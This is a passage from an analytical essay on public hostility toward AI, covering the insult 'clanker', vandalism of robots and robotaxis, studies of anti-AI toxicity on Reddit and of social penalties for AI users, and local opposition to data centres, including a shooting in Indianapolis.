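Some people who say "clanker" may feel real contempt for machines as a group. Aleksic told NPR that the word inherently sets up an "us" and a "them", and people apply it to chatbots, delivery robots and phone menus alike, as the theory would predict. But people can dislike a whole class of products, such as leaf blowers, without regarding them as a rival group. Researchers could test this by comparing how pedestrians treat a delivery robot that drives itself and an identical one that a person steers remotely. If pedestrians insulted both equally, they would seem to object to having machines on the pavement, whereas if they insulted only the self-driving one, they would seem to object to AI.

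Nicole Holliday, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Rolling Stone India that slurs usually come from a powerful majority and target a minority. People who insult AI see themselves as the weaker side and the insult as self-defence, so others tolerate it more readily. That separates "clanker" from most racial slurs, but it offers limited reassurance because persecutors have often believed they were defending themselves against a powerful enemy. The cases differ in who actually has the power, and AI companies do have a great deal of it.

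For many others, using the word is a game that imitates racism and has little to do with machines. In the student newspaper column *Robophobia is all too human*, Kaak (2025) argues that the sketches let bigots say slurs with plausible deniability, and that they assume the rise of AI is comparable to the plight of Black Americans. Know Your Meme (2025) records a dispute over whether the jokes are harmless, given how many of the new slurs borrow from racist language. The joke's origins on the Star Wars forum support Kaak's suspicion, but they do not show what every later user meant. The father in the most popular sketch may well be mocking prejudice.

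The jokes could do harm whatever their intent. Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson argued in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (2004) that jokes at a group's expense make already prejudiced people more tolerant of discrimination, because the laughter suggests that nobody will object, though they do not make tolerant people prejudiced. If robot sketches work in the same way, the people at risk are Black Americans and Latinos. Hostility to an outgroup of machines would then hurt human minorities who had done nothing to provoke it, which would be an odd result for the theory of persecution. Research on automation and attitudes to immigrants points in a similar direction.

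"Clanker" can also express anger at whoever owns or operates the machine. Gallego's callers are annoyed that a company has saved money by making them shout at a computer, and his bill would remove the complaint by giving them a person to talk to. Aleksic connects the word's popularity to AI taking jobs and replacing people who make videos and pictures for a living. In such cases, people using the word are objecting to a company's decision, and the theory of persecution adds little to an explanation based on ordinary grievance.

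One person can mean all of these things at different times, and viewers can rarely tell which from a video of someone shouting at a robot. Aleksic thinks this ambiguity helped the word spread, because social media algorithms reward strong reactions. The same clip can attract people who dislike AI and people who enjoy being offensive, so the word's popularity is a poor measure of how much people hate machines.

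### From hitchBOT to burning robotaxis

People attacked robots in public long before "clanker" became popular. The best-known early case is hitchBOT, a talking robot about the size of a child, with a bucket for a body and pool noodles for limbs. Two Canadian researchers, David Harris Smith and Frauke Zeller, built it to find out whether robots could trust people. It could not walk, but it crossed Canada in 2014 by getting rides from drivers. In August 2015, it was two weeks into a trip across the United States when someone in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms.

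Nobody has identified hitchBOT's attacker or explained the motive. The robot replaced no workers and was not used by a company or the police, so anger at its owner is an unlikely explanation. Contempt for robots is no better supported, and the attack may have been ordinary vandalism. The public response was mostly affectionate, and people in Philadelphia offered to rebuild the robot.

In other cases people had reason to resent what the machine was doing. In 2017 an animal charity in San Francisco hired a security robot to patrol the pavements around its building, partly to keep away homeless people who camped there. Attackers put a tarpaulin over the robot, knocked it down and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors, disabling its vision. The city then told the charity to keep the robot off the pavement or face fines.

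Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, met more sustained hostility in Chandler, Arizona. Local journalists counted at least 21 incidents there in about two years up to late 2018. People slashed a tyre, threw rocks and tried to force Waymo's vans off the road. One man pointed a revolver at a van with a human safety driver at the wheel. He told police that he despised the cars and mentioned the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber had struck and killed in nearby Tempe in March 2018. Another resident, who had driven his Jeep at the vans, told *The New York Times* that one had nearly hit his ten-year-old son and that he did not want to become the company's "real-world mistake".

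Both men cited safety concerns and objected to a company testing its product on their streets without their consent. In that respect they resemble the Luddites who broke the frames of particular hosiers. But the man with the revolver blamed Waymo for a death that another company's car had caused. He may have treated all driverless cars as one group, as the theory predicts, or reasoned that they shared a dangerous technology.

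San Francisco's protesters were better organised. In 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless car, and encouraged people to put cones on them. The group complained that the cars blocked emergency vehicles and that the police could obtain their camera recordings. Coning does no damage and ends when somebody removes the cone, so it was closer to a sit-in than to an assault.

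On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown. People broke its windows, covered it with graffiti and threw a firework inside, and the fire destroyed it. Witnesses described onlookers applauding, but the attackers made no demands. The crowd may have attacked the car simply because it was expensive and had nobody inside to defend it. San Franciscans also burned a city bus after a baseball victory in 2012, and nobody took that as a sign of hostility to buses. Many residents did have grounds for complaint about driverless cars, though. One from Cruise, a rival company, had dragged a pedestrian along a street in the city four months earlier, and a Waymo had hit a cyclist the same week as the fire.

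In Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, people set fire to at least five Waymos and painted slogans against the agency on them. Some commentators thought protesters had chosen the cars because of their cameras, and Los Angeles police had published Waymo footage that spring while investigating a hit-and-run. Waymo thought its cars had merely been in the way. Both explanations could be true of different people in the crowd, and neither requires hostility to AI.

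### Delivery robots and robotaxis in 2026

Attackers began to mention AI more directly once companies had put large numbers of delivery robots on the streets. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a delivery robot and slamming it on to the pavement, and captioned the video "Protecting the world from AI". The video drew nearly 2.5 million views, according to The Business Times. The robot was delivering takeaway food and posed no threat to the world, so attacking it for being "AI" fits the prediction that any member of the category becomes a target. The caption could also be a joke for viewers. In other incidents, a crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a robot and pounded on it, and a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge.

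*Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia* (Byrne, 2026) describes attacks on the robots that Uber Eats introduced in the city in March. One person kicked a robot over at around midnight, and someone sat on another and wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. The article also quotes Philip Dames, an engineer at Temple University, who saw "the whole spectrum" of reactions. Most people barely glanced at the machines. News reports and viral videos leave those people out, which makes hostility look more common than it is. An artist, Madison Polidoro, tried to improve relations between people and robots by building a pink robot with blond hair and a lolling tongue, called Orifice the Awebot.

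Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, spent months standing in front of Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia but did not damage any. She told PhillyVoice (*A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*, 2026) that she was protesting against "corporations that displace human delivery workers in order to enrich their own bottom line". In October, police arrested her for disorderly conduct after she repeatedly refused to let a robot finish its delivery. She maintained that her protest was lawful and said she would do it again.

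Other people objected because they said the robots had hurt them, which is a complaint about conduct that a court can settle. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reports that a woman sued, alleging that a delivery robot repeatedly struck and injured her, and that a cyclist in New Jersey plans to sue Uber and another company after a similar collision.

Surveillance has also become a more plausible motive, though attackers seldom mention it. Delivery robots and robotaxis need cameras to navigate, and their operators can share what the cameras record. *Pair of Juveniles Arrested After Waymo Reports 'AR-Style' Ghost Gun to SFPD* (Ruskin, 2026) reports that San Francisco police arrested two young passengers in September 2026 after Waymo alerted officers to an assault rifle in the car. Many people would be glad that the company did so, but it confirms that passengers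 in driverless taxis can be monitored and gives people who regard the cars as an arm of the police a factual basis for that view.

The authorities have mostly protected the machines. Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 over an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood that a bystander had filmed, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). Philadelphia police arrested a woman who had only stood in a robot's way. Bystanders sometimes help the robots too. Before Gonzalez confronted the man in Los Angeles, Gonzalez had already set the same robot back on its wheels once that day. The theory predicts that officials or neighbours will permit the harm, but on American streets they mostly have not. The closest thing to permission comes from the online audience for videos like the one from Sacramento.

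People attacked hitchBOT and the vans in Chandler years before "clanker" was a common insult, so such slurs did not start the violence, though they may since have encouraged more of it. San Francisco had also restricted delivery robots on its pavements before then, in 2017, mainly for the safety of pedestrians.

### What makes people bully robots

News reports seldom establish what attackers thought about a robot's mind, but researchers in Japan had the chance to ask children who kept abusing one. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes a humanoid robot that wandered around a shopping mall. Children repeatedly blocked its path and called it names, and some kicked or punched it. The researchers built a statistical model that estimated the risk of abuse from the length of the interaction, the number of people nearby, and whether those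 people were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres, a rough way to tell adults from children. When the estimated risk rose, the robot moved towards adults. Children abused it less often when it did this.

The finding that a robot is safer near adults fits the idea that abuse depends on what onlookers will tolerate, but it reveals little about hatred. In a companion study, *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?*, Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot over 13 days. Most of them thought of it as humanlike, and about half believed that it could perceive what they were doing to it. They abused it mainly out of curiosity about its reactions or for enjoyment. Seeing a mind in the robot did not prevent these children from abusing it, and may have been part of the attraction, since some of them wanted to see it react.

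Adults in a laboratory showed the opposite pattern. Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots Get Bullied*, had people converse with a robot on a screen and measured how abusive their replies were. They varied how humanlike the robot was and primed some participants to feel powerful, because earlier research had found that feeling powerful leads people to see less mind in others. Participants who attributed less mind to the robot were more verbally aggressive in three of the four resulting conditions. The exception was the condition with the less humanlike robot and no priming.

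The result supports the prediction that people are more willing to harm something when they see less mind in it, but the experiment's other findings weaken the comparison with human victims. Feeling powerful did not make participants see less mind in the robot, and how humanlike the robot looked did not by itself predict aggression. Keijsers and Bartneck concluded that people can dehumanise robots, but not through the same process as they dehumanise humans. The link is also a correlation. Some people may insult a robot because they think it has no mind, while others may come to think so because they have insulted it.

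The two groups probably differ because they wanted different things. An adult who thinks a program feels nothing has no moral reason to be polite to it and loses nothing by being rude. The children wanted to see what would happen. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham also distinguish violence for gain from violence as punishment. The man who told a delivery robot that it sucked behaved as if he were punishing it, although he may only have been drunk, since *The Business Times* describes him as "tottering".

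Christoph Bartneck and Jun Hu had earlier shown that adults can easily be led to mistreat a machine. In *Exploring the Abuse of Robots* (2008), they repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders participants to give someone increasingly severe electric shocks. In Milgram's best-known version, 65% of participants went to the maximum. When a robot received the shocks, every participant did. Most of them presumably reasoned that a robot cannot feel pain. Their obedience is therefore better evidence of common sense than of cruelty, and should not count as a step towards persecuting anyone.

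### When the target cannot suffer

A person who survives a beating may be in pain for months and afraid to go out. Other members of the same group hear about it and become afraid too, which is often what the attackers intend. As far as anyone knows, smashing a delivery robot causes no pain or fear in robots. The others continue along their routes, and the company sends a replacement. Whether a future AI system might suffer is a separate question, which none of these attackers raised.

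Someone who kicks a machine may have no moral restraint to overcome, because there is no victim, so the kick is weak evidence of what he would do to a human being. An attack is stronger evidence when the attacker goes ahead even though someone could get hurt. The man in Chandler aimed a revolver at a van with a driver inside, and nothing he said about the danger of driverless cars justified threatening that driver.

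Attacks on driverless cars put passengers at risk because the cars are designed to stop when a person stands in front of them. Anyone can hold a car in place, and the passengers cannot take the wheel and leave. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes an attack by vandals in San Francisco that left a passenger helpless and in grave danger. Whether or not the vandals cared that somebody was inside, their attack on a company's property became an attack on a customer who had neither built the car nor decided to put it on the road.

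## Whom the online conflict over generative AI attacks

The passenger stranded in a Waymo was a customer, and online, too, people who are angry about AI often turn on those who use it. They call the machines "clankers", and have coined "AI bro" for someone who promotes AI and "cogsucker", a play on an obscenity, for someone attached to a chatbot. Supporters of AI call their critics luddites in return. This exchange of insults is not what one would expect if a majority were persecuting a minority.

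### Counting insults on Reddit

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured whom these insults attack. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, which are user-run forums on Reddit, written between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026. Twenty-one of the forums are dedicated to the conflict over AI: fifteen oppose AI, four support it and two host arguments between the sides. The other four, which include r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI, are large general AI forums.

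The researchers removed deleted posts and posts with almost no text, which left about 336,000. A language model classified each post, based on its title and text, as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make somebody leave the discussion. Harsh criticism of a company counted only if it was insulting. The model then labelled each toxic post with one main target, such as AI systems, AI companies, "pro-AI people" or "anti-AI people". Anyone who uses, defends or promotes AI counted as pro-AI.

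Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand to check the model. They considered 105 of the 382 posts sampled from the conflict forums toxic, or 27%. The model missed 22 of these, often because they were sarcastic, and wrongly flagged 25 others, so its errors nearly cancelled out in the overall rate. It was less reliable about targets. The model and the researchers agreed that 88 posts in the whole sample were toxic. They disagreed about the target of 30 of these, but the model mixed up the two sides in only five.

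By the model's count, 30.0% of posts in the conflict forums were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones.

| Type of forum | Posts analysed | Toxic posts | Main target of the toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | Anti-AI people (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | Pro-AI people (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

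Multiplying the rates by the shares suggests that nearly a quarter of all posts in the pro-AI forums insulted opponents of AI, and about one in seven posts in the anti-AI forums insulted supporters of AI.

A few large forums account for much of this. r/DefendingAIArt supplied 94% of the pro-AI posts. In the other three pro-AI forums, fewer than 10% of posts were toxic. The higher pro-AI rate is therefore poor evidence that supporters of AI are ruder than its critics. The three largest anti-AI forums mostly attacked people, while several smaller ones mostly attacked AI. In r/clankers, 84.1% of toxic posts were about AI systems. In seven of the 13 anti-AI forums that Zhang and colleagues could compare, AI's supporters received more abuse than AI systems and companies did. A forum can evidently be very hostile to AI but not to the people who like it, or the reverse.

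The study had a category for companies but none for the individuals who work at them, so it cannot show how often people insulted an engineer or an executive. It does show that much of the abuse falls on people who may have done no more than use AI to make a picture or defend someone who did.

In the general forums, only about 1.4% of all posts were toxic and attacked something other than AI systems and companies. People who want to fight presumably seek out forums where they can. The two kinds of forum also differ in size, subject and moderation, so the gap between 30.0% and 4.4% does not prove that taking a side makes people hostile.

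Reddit's users are not a representative sample of the public. About half the posts in the conflict forums had no text below the title, and Zhang and colleagues excluded these along with all images and replies. Much of the mockery in such forums is posted as images, and much of the arguing happens in the replies. Moderators may also have removed the worst posts before anyone could study them.

The toxicity label is also broad. The researchers' examples of toxic posts include one that calls opponents of AI pathetic frauds and another that wishes death on people who promote AI, and each counts as one toxic post. A rate of 30% therefore cannot show how many writers wanted anyone hurt, or how many praised people who had attacked AI executives. The researchers did not ask whether the writers thought of their targets as less than human, so their work does not test the prediction about dehumanisation.

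### Growth without escalation

The number of analysed posts in the conflict forums grew from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. The share of toxic posts rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, then stopped rising. The monthly share stayed between 26.7% and 35.2% from 2024 onwards.

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much better image generator, and users posted huge numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Few events seem more likely to threaten illustrators' income and pride in their craft. The number of posts in the conflict forums rose by 141% that month, but the share that were toxic stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April.

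More people joined the argument, and they were about as rude as those already there. This counts somewhat against the prediction that greater threat makes people more hostile, because the average post did not become nastier, although nobody measured how threatened the writers felt. The number of insults still grew with the number of posts, so their targets would have seen more of them. Because the label shows only whether a post was toxic, a shift from mockery to death wishes could have gone unnoticed.

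### Do the people who insult also act?

Zhang and colleagues also found 3,312 posts about concrete actions against AI, which allows a partial test of the prediction that words lead to exclusion and then to violence. In the conflict forums, most of these posts were about ways to interfere with the data that companies use to train AI.

Authors who posted about an action were less likely to post something toxic than others who posted about as much and were most active in the same forum. The raw figures show the opposite, partly because people who post a lot have more chances to do both. Of the 2,464 authors who posted about an action, 27.4% had also posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all authors. After the researchers allowed for how much each author posted, the odds of toxic posting were 1.41 times as high among authors who wrote about actions as among others. After they also allowed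 for the forum in which each author was most active, the ratio fell to 0.69.

The order of events does not fit the prediction either. If individuals escalated from insults to deeds, most of the 676 authors who did both should have written the toxic post first, but 46.9% did, about what chance would produce.

This is good evidence against the idea that each angry person progresses from words to action, but the actions were mild. Many posts only asked whether a tool worked, and the tools protect pictures or waste a company's computing time. Abusing strangers does not help someone keep her drawings out of a training set. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the rare person who moves from online abuse to physical attack.

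The prediction might still hold for groups. Across 15 forums, those where more of the abuse was aimed at AI's supporters also had more discussion of the main protective tools. Some members could be creating a hostile mood in which others feel justified in acting. A simpler explanation is that some forums are full of artists, who have reasons both to dislike AI's supporters and to protect their pictures.

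Some forums exclude opponents, and people on both sides want this. In 2023 the moderators of an anti-AI forum banned AI supporters by hand because the bots that normally did so were not working. In 2026 a member of a pro-AI forum asked why it had no bot to ban members of anti-AI forums. Explicit plans to pressure opponents were rare. Zhang and colleagues found 25 posts about harassment or pressure in the pro-AI and anti-AI forums, and only ten proposed or described a concrete step, such as reporting opponents to Reddit's administrators. But they searched mainly for tool names and general terms such as "boycott", so they probably missed some harassment.

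### Artists under suspicion

A group that bans AI art has to decide which pictures are AI-generated, and people are bad at this. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 12,500 participants could tell whether an image was AI-generated only about 62% of the time. Any group that judges pictures by eye will therefore accuse some artists who didn't use AI.

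In December 2022 Ben Moran, a digital artist based in Vietnam, posted an illustration called "a muse in warzone" on r/Art, a forum with 22 million members. According to Vice, the moderators removed it and banned Moran for breaking their rule against AI art. Moran had spent about a month on the picture and offered to send the working file. A moderator replied that even if Moran had painted it, it was "so obviously an A.I.-prompted design that it doesn't matter", Artnet News reported. The moderator also told Moran to find a different style, according to Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art*.

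The rule against AI art concerned how somebody had made a picture. Under the moderator's reply, however, Moran was to be punished for resembling the people the rule was meant to exclude, whatever Moran had done. This comes close to the prediction that any member of a category becomes a target. Other Reddit users were outraged, and the dispute grew until the forum went into lockdown.

In October 2026 the musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan wrote in *Not Everything is AI Art* that viewers accuse him of using AI art in every video. He explains that he did not fully credit an illustrator he had hired for his latest one, because the accusations might damage the man's reputation. The viewers wanted to defend artists, but their accusations led to an artist not being fully credited. Jordan also admits that a couple of AI-generated image files had slipped into earlier videos, so the viewers were not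 always wrong.

Chinese artists who draw anime characters on commission have developed a formal trial for people suspected of using AI. Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had taken part in an *AI duidu*, a bet in which the suspect has to draw live on camera. The accuser and the artist usually each give an intermediary a stake, often two or three times the price of a commission. The accuser then sets a subject, and the artist draws it while viewers watch for signs of cheating. Afterwards, recognised artists and experienced customers vote on whether the original picture was made with AI. In one case, 157 of 202 voters found against the artist.

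An artist who refuses the challenge looks guilty, and one who tries to prove her innocence another way may only give her accusers more evidence. One interviewee dismissed an artist's video of his own drawing process because it began with clean lines instead of a rough draft. Artists who lose may be blacklisted and lose commissions. The accusers won most of the bets, although one interviewee thought this was because artists whose work showed no problems were less likely to be challenged. Shen and colleagues found few ways for a wrongly accused artist to recover her reputation.

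Medieval inquisitors also treated a poor defence as a sign of guilt, but here some accused artists propose the bet themselves, and an artist who wins keeps the accuser's stake as compensation. Customers also have a legitimate complaint if they paid for hand-drawn work and did not get it. Only three of the 17 interviewees had been accused, and none of the three had won, so the study provides little evidence of how artists fare after a vote clears them.

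### The social cost of using AI at work

People other than artists are also suspicious of AI users. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes in detail. In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software tool at work, and those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier and less competent. The second experiment suggested that they were right. Its 1,215 participants read about employees who had received help from AI, from another source or not at all, and rated the AI users as the laziest and least competent.

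In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who never used AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it, while those who used it often tended to prefer daily users. This resembles the favouritism Tajfel's schoolboys showed toward their own group, though each manager may simply have judged AI by their own experience of it. In the last experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was digital and well suited to AI.

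*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,026 engineers saw the same piece of computer code. Those who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average.

People will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), participants first counted emojis in five pictures for a bonus of up to £1, and some had an AI system's answers available. Another 491 people in Britain then received 40p each and could spend any of it to destroy the bonuses of participants who had answered everything correctly. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of a bonus, and nobody gained money from it.

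| How the worker had done the task | Average share of bonus destroyed |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 10% |
| AI available but not used | 10% |
| AI used for one picture | 14% |
| AI used for three pictures | 25% |
| AI used for all five | 36% |

Participants destroyed some money even when no AI was involved, so only the increase above 10% is a penalty for using AI. This penalty rose steadily with the amount of work the person had avoided, as one would expect if participants thought the money undeserved. If they had been punishing membership of a group called "AI users", the penalty should have jumped at the first use and then levelled off. The penalty rose less steeply among participants who regularly used AI themselves.

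The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Scott Claessens and two colleagues. People were criticised much more for using AI for social tasks that bind people together than for using it to write code or organise schedules. Because the criticism depended on the task, this research also suggests that people judge the act rather than being prejudiced against a kind of person.

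Disapproval of AI use may fall hardest on people who already face prejudice. Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for using AI among women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found that the employee's age and gender made no difference. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* argues that observers tend to picture AI users as wealthy, white, male and young, and are more likely to suspect members of marginalised groups of using AI to hide a lack of ability. If so, disapproval of AI use gives people a new reason to act on old prejudices, as automation seems to do with hostility to immigrants.

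### A persecuted minority or one side of a feud?

Supporters of AI can fairly claim to be outnumbered on Reddit, where the anti-AI forums had nearly three times as many posts as the pro-AI forums. But they return the abuse at least as often, and they can exclude their opponents from forums they run. Their critics see themselves as a few artists facing some of the richest companies in the world. Each side can present itself as the threatened minority, but neither has the power over the other that a medieval king had over his Jewish subjects.

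The online conflict over generative AI is more like the Robbers Cave experiment, which had two evenly matched groups, than like the pogroms. However, the boys in the experiment did not choose their teams, while people on Reddit have chosen a side in a dispute about whether companies may use artists' work without permission. A settlement could remove the cause of their hostility, even if the insults have since become a habit.

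Artists suspected of using AI are in a weaker position than AI's declared supporters. They depend on the group that accuses them, they can lose income, and a moderator or a vote may decide their case without appeal. This makes them more like heretics than Jews, because the Church accused heretics, who were its own members, of betraying it. The artists suffer far less harm than heretics did, since they can open a new account or find customers elsewhere. Outside authorities also do not necessarily tolerate the abuse. One accused artist whom Shen and colleagues interviewed reported her online abusers to the Chinese police, who opened a case for insult.

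## Opposition to data centres

Opposition to data centres has become the largest organised form of hostility to AI in the United States, though it is debatable how much of it is about AI. Data centres are buildings full of servers that store data and, increasingly, train and run AI models. Opponents usually want a council to stop a company from building one near their homes.

### Counting the opponents

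Most published figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs that tracks opposition through local news, government filings, petitions and social media. *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers the period up to March 2025, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states. Data Center Watch had found 396 by the end of that year, according to Fortune (2026), and 833 three months later. Growth almost stopped in the next quarter, when the count was 843, with groups in every state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

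The number of disrupted projects has fallen since its peak. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. In the next three months they blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, still more than half of the large developments the researchers began tracking in that period.

These totals probably overstate what opponents have achieved. A project counts as blocked if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and as delayed if its timetable has slipped but the developer still wants approval. The first report valued the blocked projects at $18 billion. A single project in Arizona accounted for $14 billion of that, and its developer announced a similar one nearby three months after withdrawing it. Data Center Watch warns that power supplies, incentives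 and market conditions also hold projects up. The "groups" it counts range from a few neighbours with a petition to local chapters of the Sierra Club, and some of them mainly oppose power plants or transmission lines. Data Center Watch also sells detailed versions of its reports, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Despite opposition, the number of planned and operating data centre projects nearly tripled between March and August 2026, according to Construction Dive.

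### Bills, water and secrecy

Opponents' most common complaints are about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Bills are a concern because a large data centre may need new power lines and substations. If the utility spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay for equipment they did not need. "It doesn't go to the developer," Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune, said of the cost. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility."

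*Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an analysis of hundreds of local government meetings in which 90% of public comments on data centres were negative, mostly because of water and power. People who are content with a project have little reason to attend a meeting about it, so this figure is better evidence of what people object to than of how many object.

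Many opponents also feel that they were not consulted. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, cites research on data-sharing projects suggesting that a backlash is more likely when communities feel poorly informed or learn too late that companies are involved. Some developers have had local officials sign non-disclosure agreements covering a project's terms, and some states now restrict the practice. Complaints about secrecy concern a company's conduct, and the company could address them by publishing its plans.

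Opponents come from both main parties. Data Center Watch reviewed statements by elected officials in districts with proposed large data centres. Of those who had publicly opposed a project, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Most large projects are in Republican states, so these figures do not mean that Republicans are more likely to object. Conservatives more often criticise tax breaks, while progressives more often criticise environmental damage. Both worry about the power grid.

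The wider public seems to dislike data centres more when they are close to home. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) cites a national poll by the news outlet Heatmap in which supporters outnumbered opponents by about two percentage points. In a later poll about AI data centres in people's own communities, 59% were opposed, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. Opposition may also have grown between the two polls.

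### Hearings, lawsuits and elections

A typical campaign starts with residents writing letters and speaking at public meetings. In Peculiar, Missouri, a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar formed to fight a proposed $1.5 billion data centre because of its appearance, noise and effect on property values. In August 2024, two months after the protests began, the town's aldermen sent the plan back to the planning committee. In October the town removed data centres from the uses its zoning code allowed, which ended the project.

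Better-funded organisations go to court. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a nonprofit, has challenged the environmental reviews of several data centres. In two of these cases, the rulings did not depend on the judges' views of AI. One temporarily halted work on a very large site near Rochester, according to MPR News' *Judge halts construction of Pine Island's hyperscale data center* (2026). In the other, the state's Court of Appeals found that the city of Faribault needed more definite information before deciding whether a full environmental study was necessary (MPR News, 2026).

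Local governments had adopted 603 temporary bans and other restrictions in 445 counties by October 2026, according to *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026). The same study reports that voters rejected all 42 data-centre proposals on the ballot that November. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) had listed only 17 ballot measures for the whole election cycle, so the two sources probably count different things. States have been more hesitant than counties, although Maine came within one House vote of imposing the first statewide ban.

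Voters have also removed local officials for supporting data centres. In 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project the following month. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data centre. However, Data Center Watch found little evidence nationally that the issue consistently decides elections.

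### A drive-in site in Indianapolis

Metrobloks, a Los Angeles developer, wants to build a $500 million data centre in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood of Indianapolis. The site is a former drive-in cinema close to homes, a public library and one of the area's only grocery stores. Residents began to organise against the plan in 2025, citing pollution, utility bills and tax breaks. Metrobloks replied that, unlike the technology giants, it was a small business that builds small data centres in cities.

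In February 2026, six Indianapolis city councillors declared their support for residents opposing a Metrobloks data centre in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood, half an hour before a rezoning hearing (WFYI, 2026). The city's Metropolitan Development Commission approved the rezoning on 1 April. Cierra Johnson, who leads a neighbourhood group, told WIBC that she still hoped the company would "pack up their things and go home" (*Metrobloks' $500M Data Center Approved for Indy Neighborhood*). Five people who live or own homes nearby sued on 1 May, together with the Hoosier Environmental Council (The Indiana Lawyer, *Martindale-Brightwood residents cite environmental concerns in suit against data center plan*). WFYI's *Martindale-Brightwood residents take data center fight to court, citing environmental racism* (2026) describes the dispute as also being about which neighbourhoods have to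 live beside industrial buildings. The full council approved the project three days after the lawsuit was filed (WFYI, *Indianapolis council approves data center for Martindale-Brightwood*, 2026).

Metrobloks had obtained its rezoning, but it also wanted $56 million in tax incentives. In October it offered to invest $22.5 million in the neighbourhood if the city granted the incentives. *Residents leave data center meeting with more questions than answers* (Benson, 2026) reports that many residents were still as opposed as before and Johnson was thinking of moving away.

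The theory of persecution predicts that compensation will do little to calm hostility, and here it did little. But people could refuse this offer without hating whoever made it. The neighbourhood would have received less than half of what the city gave up in taxes, and Johnson was also worried about her family's health and safety, which a community fund would not protect.

Opponents elsewhere in the city have done better. In December, another developer withdrew its request for tax breaks, which left the future of a $2 billion project unclear (Fenwick, 2026, *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks*).

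### Gunshots and sabotage

Ron Gibson, a city councillor, supported the Metrobloks project. On the morning of 6 April 2026, five days after the commission's vote, police found bullet holes in his front door. Gibson said someone had fired 13 shots, and the attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Nobody was hurt. Police called the shooting an isolated, targeted incident, and the FBI joined the investigation. Investigators had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported on the case, and apparently no one has been arrested since.

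Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) describes the shooting as the first violence in the county's disputes over data centres. Protect Martindale Brightwood, a group residents formed to oppose the project, condemned the attack. "We will not allow violence to define this movement," it said in a statement to Mirror Indy (2026). Other opponents are trying to unseat Gibson. In April, organisers with the Black Church Coalition warned him and other councillors that they would face opposition at the next election, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

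Without a suspect, nobody can tell whether the attacker hated AI, feared for the neighbourhood or had some other quarrel with Gibson. The choice of victim suggests anger about a decision, because Gibson had publicly backed this data centre but does not run one or build AI systems. In that respect, the shooting is more like the murder of William Horsfall, the mill owner whom Luddites killed for installing shearing frames, than like a pogrom, which targets people for belonging to a group.

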